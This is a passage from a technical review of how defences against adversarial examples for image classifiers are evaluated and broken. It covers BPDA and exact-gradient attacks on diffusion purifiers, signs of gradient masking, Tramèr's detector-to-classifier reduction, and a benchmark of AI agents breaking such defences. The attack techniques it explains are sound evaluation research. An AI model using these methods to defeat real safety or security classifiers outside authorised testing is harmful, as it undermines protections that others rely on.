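The identity was a poor match for this preprocessor. The reconstruction hardly altered the masked picture, so the classifier received something close to a picture with missing pixels. Tramèr and colleagues tried to fix this by computing the exact gradient through the mask and using the identity only for the reconstruction, but the attack became slightly weaker, so the mismatch was probably not the main obstacle. Most of the attack's improvement came from averaging over the masks. Much of the accuracy that remained under attack came from the classifier itself, which they could not reduce below 10% accuracy even without the preprocessor.

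### Thirteen sign steps in a row

*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) used an attack as a preprocessor. Before classifying a picture, the system starts from a random point near it and runs 13 PGD steps against a second, smaller network. The steps may change each pixel by up to 0.2, a visible amount. The main classifier trains on pictures altered this way. Each step takes the sign of the gradient and clips the result.

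Xiao and Zheng used BPDA to attack the system, substituting tanh or soft sign for the sign function and a smooth slope for the clipping. The attack worked when the preprocessor took one or two steps, but found hardly any adversarial examples when it took more than four. They explain that each step adds its own approximation error. For example, if every step made the derivative 20% too large, it would be 44% too large after two steps and almost 11 times its true value after 13.

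They also substituted the identity for the whole preprocessor. The table shows how well this attack worked on CIFAR-10 as they trained the second network for longer. The distance is the L-infinity distance between the original picture and the average of 5,000 random outputs of the preprocessor. Accuracy without an attack was between 82% and 83% in every row.

| Second network | Distance from original | Accuracy under BPDA with the identity |
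|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.005 | 30.6% |
| 2 rounds of training | 0.036 | 40.0% |
| 5 rounds | 0.067 | 46.4% |
| 10 rounds | 0.130 | 62.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.272 | 80.5% |

The last distance exceeds the paper's stated limit of 0.2 on the change, so the distances are more reliable as a ranking than as exact values. The ranking supports the view that the identity function is a worse substitute the further the output is from the input.

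The table does not show that adversarial examples become rarer. The most successful attack on the finished system used no gradient from it. This attack used adversarial examples made for a separately trained network and left an accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 80.2% for the best BPDA attack. The system's true accuracy under attack may be far below 78.1%, because such transfer attacks can be weak. Against an ordinary adversarially trained network, the same transfer attack left 77.5%, while PGD left 42.7%. No one seems to have published a break of Xiao and Zheng's defence since, but that may only mean that few people have tried.

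### Defences designed to violate the assumption

If BPDA with the identity needs g(x) ≈ x, a defender can choose a preprocessor g that changes images substantially without changing their labels. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues argue for this approach in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020). They want a preprocessor that preserves the classifier's answers, produces an output far from its input, behaves randomly and has no derivative. One of their designs combines a form of compression with random resizing and padding, and another combines a form of compression with random dropping and shifting of pixels. They report that targeted attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT.

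However, these requirements block only particular attacks. BPDA allows substitutes other than the identity, and EOT doesn't need a differentiable preprocessor, as the attack on image quilting showed. Tramèr and colleagues object more generally that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but still isn't robust.

The defence BaRT shows how misleading a weak substitute can be. It applies a random series of image transformations, many of which change the image substantially. Raff and colleagues, who designed BaRT, tested it with BPDA, using neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* compares the gradients from this method with other gradients on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD.

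| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy, all transformations | Accuracy, differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |
| Exact | not applicable | 26.1% |

The trained imitations did worse than the identity, although they were meant to match the transformations more closely. The paper suggests several possible reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels up to about 11 places away, so the network cannot reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further across a 224-pixel picture. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The networks learned from unaltered pictures, but during the attack they receive pictures that other transformations have already changed. Because the attack multiplies the derivatives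 of successive transformations, one bad imitation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

Even with exact gradients, the usual EOT attack left 70.8% accuracy on a version of the defence that used only differentiable transformations and was tuned for robustness. A better loss and optimiser reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

According to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), the randomness in such designs can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who tries repeatedly, and is often unnecessary for robustness. If a random defence fails on 5% of attempts with a given picture, an attacker who submits that picture 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success.

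### Searching without a gradient

Score-based attacks need only the system's numerical outputs, such as logits or a detector score, and estimate a direction from how these change as the input varies. Decision-based attacks, which use only the final answer, typically start from a heavily altered image that already succeeds and move it towards the original, keeping only changes that preserve the success. Flat regions don't block this search if its steps are large enough to cross them.

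Tramèr and colleagues say that decision-based attacks can match gradient-based ones if run until they stop improving. But score-based and decision-based attacks both do badly against randomised defences unless the attacker averages over the randomness. ME-Net withstood one attack of each kind in its designers' tests, but Tramèr and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence of robustness.

Transfer attacks take less work but usually succeed less than half the time, so they rarely disprove a claimed robustness below about 50%. They work better when the attacker can build an almost identical system that is easier to attack, for instance by removing a very fine rounding step. Tramèr and colleagues describe BPDA as an attack of this kind.

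### Exact gradients through diffusion purifiers

Attackers long used approximate gradients against diffusion purifiers, which add noise to a picture and then remove it, even though exact gradients exist. Each of the many denoising steps is differentiable, but backpropagation needs the intermediate values from all of them. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB model that needs up to 25 GB of memory for only five steps.

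Checkpointing solves the memory problem. On the forward pass, the software saves only the picture produced by each step. On the backward pass, it works from the last step to the first. It reruns each step from a saved picture to recover the intermediate values, computes the derivative, and then discards those values. The gradient is exact, but the attacker has to compute every step twice. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also uses exact gradients to test purifiers.

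The identity function is a poor substitute for a diffusion purifier on the backward pass. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave the images nearly the same, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, and BPDA is much less effective against these purifiers.

In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They purified each attacked picture ten times and counted how often all ten copies received the correct label and how often most did. DiffPure is a standard diffusion purifier, and GDMP also uses the original picture to guide the removal of noise.

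| Purifier | Gradient | All ten correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact, earlier code | 36.91% | not given |
| DiffPure | Exact, corrected code | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact, earlier code | 31.05% | not given |
| GDMP | Exact, corrected code | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The earlier code was meant to compute exact gradients but did worse than BPDA. Part of the gap may come from the attack, since the earlier tests used plain PGD and the others used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Kassis and colleagues also found faults in the existing implementations. In some, rounding probably made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, so the code computed the gradient of a different computation.

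An extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. Without them, the loss has no differentiable link to the input. The original tests gave a robust accuracy of about 92%. When the attack included the missing derivatives and was tested on 128 purified copies of each picture, the majority label was correct for about 26% of pictures, and all 128 labels were correct for about 3%.

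Randomness remains a problem even with exact differentiation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that the averaged EOT gradient correlates with the gradient for a new random draw only slightly better than the gradients for two separate draws correlate with each other. An attack that uses the averaged gradient is therefore more like a transfer attack between random versions of the purifier than an attack on the version that will process the image.

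Recent papers still differ in how they compute gradients through purification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) computes exact gradients through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. *NADD* (2026) recommends a shortened purification process with fewer, longer steps as the most precise approximation, and also reports results with BPDA. *PurSAMERE* (2026) and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) rely on BPDA for their white-box tests. The audio paper, which tests a defence for detectors of fake speech, cites the computation that exact gradients would take. Attacks with exact gradients might find less robustness than these BPDA tests report, as they did for DiffPure and GDMP.

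### Signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a search has failed for lack of a useful gradient:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| One large step beats many small ones | The longer search is stuck, since it should do at least as well |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The gradient is misleading, since a white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack |
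| Unlimited distortion does not give 100% success | The attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist |
| Random sampling finds examples that gradients miss | The gradient does not lead to examples nearby |
| A much higher distortion limit does not raise success | The search cannot use the extra freedom |

Xiao and Zheng's defence shows the second sign, because the transfer attack beat BPDA. Verma and Swami's defence, which combines several classifiers through an error-correcting code, shows the third. It was still nearly 40% accurate at an L-infinity limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey. Because accuracy fell as the limit rose, its designers concluded that the defence did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code applied a sigmoid and then a logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed both operations and strengthened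 the attack, accuracy at a limit of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

Random changes can succeed for reasons other than a failing gradient. Against a defence by Li and colleagues based on a generative model, a few thousand random changes brought accuracy on MNIST below 50%. The defence was random and misclassified even an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time, so repeated attempts were bound to succeed.

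An attack can also pass a check only partly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested two purifiers with perturbation limits of up to 128/255, just above 0.5, and accuracy fell to 30% and 35%. Unless random guessing is that accurate on the task, the attack was still failing to find some adversarial examples. Running the attack for longer at the normal limit lowered the accuracy of one purifier by another 15 percentage points.

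### Sabre

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters a picture or recording before an adversarially trained classifier labels it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) points out several signs of gradient masking in Sabre's published results. Accuracy was about 93% at an L-infinity limit of 0.5, and 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy less than a single step did. The accuracy of a spoken-command classifier rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

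The cause was BPDA, which the test code used to replace the filter's gradient with that of the identity, even though the filter was differentiable. Athalye and colleagues had noted that BPDA can give a more useful gradient even for a differentiable network, but here the exact gradient was much better. When Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% with perturbations limited to 8/255.

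The designers then added a rounding step that was meant to be differentiable. From the published code, it amounts to

r(u) = round(u) − e · u

where e is a small constant. Between jumps, the slope is −e, although the function rises overall. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so however small e is, every pixel moves the wrong way. This time BPDA was the remedy: with the identity's slope of 1, the attack succeeded every time on a CIFAR-10 model that Carlini had trained with the designers' code. On MNIST, where the new version rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. An earlier study had found a success rate of 13% against such rounding alone, so Sabre seemed to add no protection.

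A third version rounded its inputs to eight levels with no substitute slope. The gradient was zero, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to be 90% accurate. Carlini deleted the rounding line during the attack and restored it for the final test, where accuracy was 0%. In the fourth version, which had no rounding, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed the direction of each step, accuracy fell to 4%. He doesn't know why the gradient pointed backwards, and the designers had not checked his adversarial examples.

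In response to the original criticism, the designers agreed that adversarial examples must exist at a limit of 0.5, but said that attacks would not necessarily find them. That is true, but it means the 93% measured the attack rather than the defence. The designers also said that their threat model covered only white-box attackers and so excluded gradient-free attacks. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it and use only the loss.

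## What an evasion result shows about a detector

A successful attack can disprove a specific claim about a detector. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a better attack may exist.

### The argument from evasion

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The designers claim that their detector, at a stated false positive rate, catches at least a certain share of the adversarial examples that an attacker who knows the detector can make within a stated distortion.
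2. An attack keeps to those limits, and the detector catches a smaller share of its adversarial examples.
3. The claim is therefore false.

Suppose a paper claims that its detector catches 95% of adversarial examples at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. If one attack fools the classifier and evades the detector on 60 of 100 images under those conditions, the claim is false, no matter how many other attacks the detector catches.

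Carlini and colleagues say that attackers must also stay within the stated limits. If designers claim that their defence withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with a larger L2 distortion does not break it, even if the change to each pixel is small, though the attack may still show that the defence has little practical use. If designers state no limits, their claim is either impossible to refute or refuted by almost any experiment.

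Carlini and Wagner also drew the broader conclusion from their ten cases that no intrinsic property was known to separate adversarial examples from natural images. An intrinsic property would be one that all adversarial examples share, whatever attack produced them. The bright border pixels in altered MNIST digits are not intrinsic, because an attacker can leave the border alone.

Each successful attack rules out one candidate for a property that all adversarial examples share, because it produces adversarial examples without that property. Ten failed candidates do not prove that no such property exists, and an eleventh could succeed. The detectors came from the first seven papers on the subject, so they were a sample of early ideas. Carlini and Wagner limited their conclusion to properties known "so far".

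The induction cannot show that detection is impossible. By definition, the classifier gets every adversarial example wrong, so a second program that recognised objects as reliably as a person could detect these examples by flagging any picture on which it disagreed with the classifier.

### Does the attacker know too much?

Hiding the detectors' parameters did little to help them in Carlini and Wagner's transfer tests, where the attacker had only a separately trained model. So the fact that real attackers rarely have a detector's parameters is a weak objection to the first premise.

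Transferred examples succeeded 98% of the time with or without Grosse's detector, and the detector increased the distortion by only 4%. Hiding the parameters more than doubled the distortion, but it also did so for networks with no detector, so most of the benefit came from hiding the classifier.

Feinman's dropout detector gave similar results. Adversarial examples made for one network fooled another 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion. Against Metzen's detector, an attacker with access to the classifier but not the detector succeeded 84% of the time, and 98% of the time with 28% more distortion. The attack on Feinman's density detector worked with no extra distortion when the attacker had only the 5% of the training data that the defender had not used.

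In most of these tests, the attacker knew the design and had plenty of similar training data, which a real attacker might not. Transfer attacks can work with less knowledge, at least when there is no detector to evade. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used plain PGD on public image models to make pictures that several closed commercial systems misperceived.

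### Distortion and false positives

Even a broken detector may force the attacker to change the picture more. Whether this is a real gain depends on the limit on changes. Metzen's detector raised the L2 distortion from 0.169 to 0.227, which would put many attacks over a limit of 0.2 but would make no difference under a limit based on what people notice.

The measured distortion is also only an upper bound on what an attacker needs, since a better search may find a closer example. For an attack with no distortion limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distortion rather than the success rate, which should always reach 100%. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar digit with a different label is less than 9, so claims of robustness to larger distortions are not credible.

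A claim about a detector can be true even if a high false positive rate makes the detector useless. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy on natural inputs may be too much. They ask for a ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Carlini and Wagner ask that evaluations report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

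### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

To show that a detector works, a designer has to show that no attack gets past it, but testing can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures far more efficiently than random testing, but it can still miss them.

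In 2017 almost no one tested a new defence with adaptive attacks. By 2018 about a third of designers did, and by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether the newer tests were good enough. They attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, including the detectors by Roth, Yin and Yu, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below the original claims. In most cases it fell to the level of an undefended or baseline model. They contacted all the designers, and all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

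The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how people used the existing tools.

Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they studied, but that result doesn't estimate how many defences would fail in general. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas and left out any that they expected to fail in the same way as another, though they dropped none after seeing the results. The study is good evidence that an adaptive test by a defence's own designers, even after peer review, is a poor predictor of how the defence will do against someone else. It doesn't show that the underlying ideas are worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues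 say that some versions of them may improve robustness.

### Making a failed attack more informative

An attack may fail because the detector is robust or because the attack is poor. Apart from the usual signs of masked gradients, Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the difference:

- Remove the parts meant to provide security, keep the other changes to the model, and attack again. If the attack still fails, the fault is probably in the attack.
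- Try any new attack on a defence that other researchers have already broken.
- Double the number of steps. If more pictures get through, the search had not finished.
- If the detector trained on one attack, test it with a different one, because it may have learned only to resist the first.

They also want results for each picture, not just for each attack. Suppose that, out of 100 pictures, one attack fools the system on the first 50 and another fools it on the other 50. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every picture.

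Published code and trained models let other people run these checks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as evaluating them. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code. By 2020, the designers of all thirteen defences had published theirs or supplied it on request.

Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as a test to pass, because some useless defences would probably satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences do not.

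### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2. This gives a way to judge a detector's results without attacking it.

Call a system with a detector robust on a natural picture x if it accepts x with the right label, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every picture within ε of x. The new classifier handles a picture x̂ as follows:

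1. Run the system on x̂. If the system accepts it, output the label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search for any picture within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and output that picture's label.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an input that the system accepts, because x itself is one and is within ε/2 of x̂. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is right too.

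For example, suppose pictures are points on a line, with a natural cat at 0 and ε equal to 4. The system labels points from −1 to 1 "cat", rejects points between 1 and 4, and labels points beyond 4 "truck". If an attacker moves the cat to 2, the system rejects it, and the classifier searches from 0 to 4, where the only accepted points are cats. If the attacker moves the cat to 3, the classifier searches from 1 to 5 and may find a truck at 4.5. The guarantee therefore extends only to ε/2.

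The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The result also holds in reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any picture that is within ε/2 of another picture the classifier labels differently. If the detector accepts a picture x̂ within ε of x, then the classifier gives x̂ the same label as the point halfway between them. That point is within ε/2 of x, so its label is correct. This step requires a halfway point, which always exists under L2 and L-infinity.

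The new classifier is far too slow to use, because searching for a picture the detector accepts is a hard optimisation problem. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than lack of computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures but does much worse on new ones. No one knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier much more robust, so a detector that implied such a classifier would be surprising.

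Tramèr applied this reasoning to fourteen published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated the robust accuracy as at least

1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate)

The results of twelve of the fourteen implied a classifier better than the best one then known. The table gives six of the fourteen.

| Detector | Pictures | Distance ε | Robust accuracy implied by the published results | Best classifier at ε/2 |
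|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, neighbour distances | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Yin, one detector per class | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (L2) | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Roth, noise and logits | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L-infinity) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Xu, feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu, counting attack steps | ImageNet | 26/255 (L-infinity) | at least 7% | 5% |

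None of the detector papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as if they held in the worst case. Attackers have since broken many of these detectors.

The check can miss a bad detector. Roth's results did not imply a record-breaking classifier, yet logit matching evaded the detector completely. The check can also wrongly flag a detector that is a real breakthrough or that turns computation into robustness. The comparison figures date from 2021, so a fair test of a new detector needs newer ones.

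The theorem shows that robust detectors are possible only if one can solve a problem about as hard as building a classifier that is robust at half the distance. A fast detector would still be useful even if it only matched the slow one built from a good classifier. The proof also requires a true distance measure. The usual measure of a patch's size is not one, so the proof does not apply to attacks that cover part of a picture with a patch.

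Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness for each picture, fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

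Adversarial training is the main defence for classifiers that has held up over time, so it is a natural one to try on detectors. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) does this with a method called RADAR. The researchers first trained a detector to tell natural pictures from ordinary PGD examples. They then trained it for 20 more rounds on examples that orthogonal PGD had made to fool both the classifier and the detector. They left the classifier unchanged, so it is as accurate on natural pictures as before, although the detector may wrongly reject some of them.

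They tested six detector networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes of ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The table gives the average attack success rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Pictures | Orthogonal PGD, before | Orthogonal PGD, after | Selective PGD, before | Selective PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 1% | 85% | 2% |
| SVHN | 98% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
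| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

Before the extra training, the detectors recognised ordinary PGD examples perfectly, but their average AUC against the two adaptive attacks on SVHN and ImageNet was 0.00. This means they almost always scored an adversarial example as more natural than a natural picture. After the training, the detectors also worked with classifiers they had not trained with, usually with an AUC of 0.99 or more.

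These results are much better than most detectors achieve against an informed attacker, but there are reasons to doubt them. The detectors were trained on orthogonal PGD, and selective PGD is very similar. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a detector with the attack used to train it is likely to overstate its robustness, even if that attack was the strongest one before training. An attack using a simple weighted sum did better than orthogonal PGD against the detector by Yun and colleagues.

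A second problem is that the attacks did worse at a larger distortion limit. At smaller limits, orthogonal PGD succeeded up to 17% of the time against some detectors, but at 16/255 it never succeeded more than 5% of the time. Any adversarial example within a smaller limit is also within the larger one, so the attack at 16/255 must have missed some.

Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss soon stopped falling and stayed far higher than before the training. They took this as a sign of robustness, but masked gradients would produce the same pattern. The attack used steps of 0.03, nearly half the limit of 0.063, so smaller steps might work better.

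RADAR's results would also be a breakthrough by Tramèr's reasoning. On CIFAR-10, one of the classifiers had an error rate of 6.6%, and almost no attacks succeeded when the detector's false positive rate was 5%. The formula gives a robust accuracy of about 88% at 16/255, which implies that a slow classifier could reach the same accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 79% at 4/255.

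In a later test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, which was also trained on adaptive attacks, did much worse against L2 attacks than against the L-infinity attacks it had trained on. This does not refute RADAR, which is a different detector, but it suggests that protection against one kind of attack may not carry over to another.

### Can anyone automate adaptive attacks?

If a program could carry out a good adaptive attack on any defence, designers could run it before publishing, and a failed attack would be stronger evidence that the defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied.

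*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr also co-wrote, tested whether AI agents could break defences against adversarial examples. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on natural pictures. The table combines figures from the first version of the paper, in March 2025, with those from the conference version that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

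| Agent | Version | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | July | 87% | 37% |

The best rate for a single model on the research defences rose from 21% to 30% in four months. These figures are more than a year old, so current agents can probably do better.

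The results count against the view that a human has to design each attack, but they are consistent with the reason for that view, which is that an attack has to be tuned to the defence. An agent that reads a defence's code and revises its attack is doing the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues said was necessary.

Success on the benchmark does not show whether the original defence works. Some of the implementations are simplified or use poor settings, and other researchers had already published attacks on several of the defences.

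An agent's failure to break a defence shows even less about that defence. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. The best agent on the research defences could not even get 20 of the 51 running in the form it needed. But the attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so designers could afford to run many before publishing.
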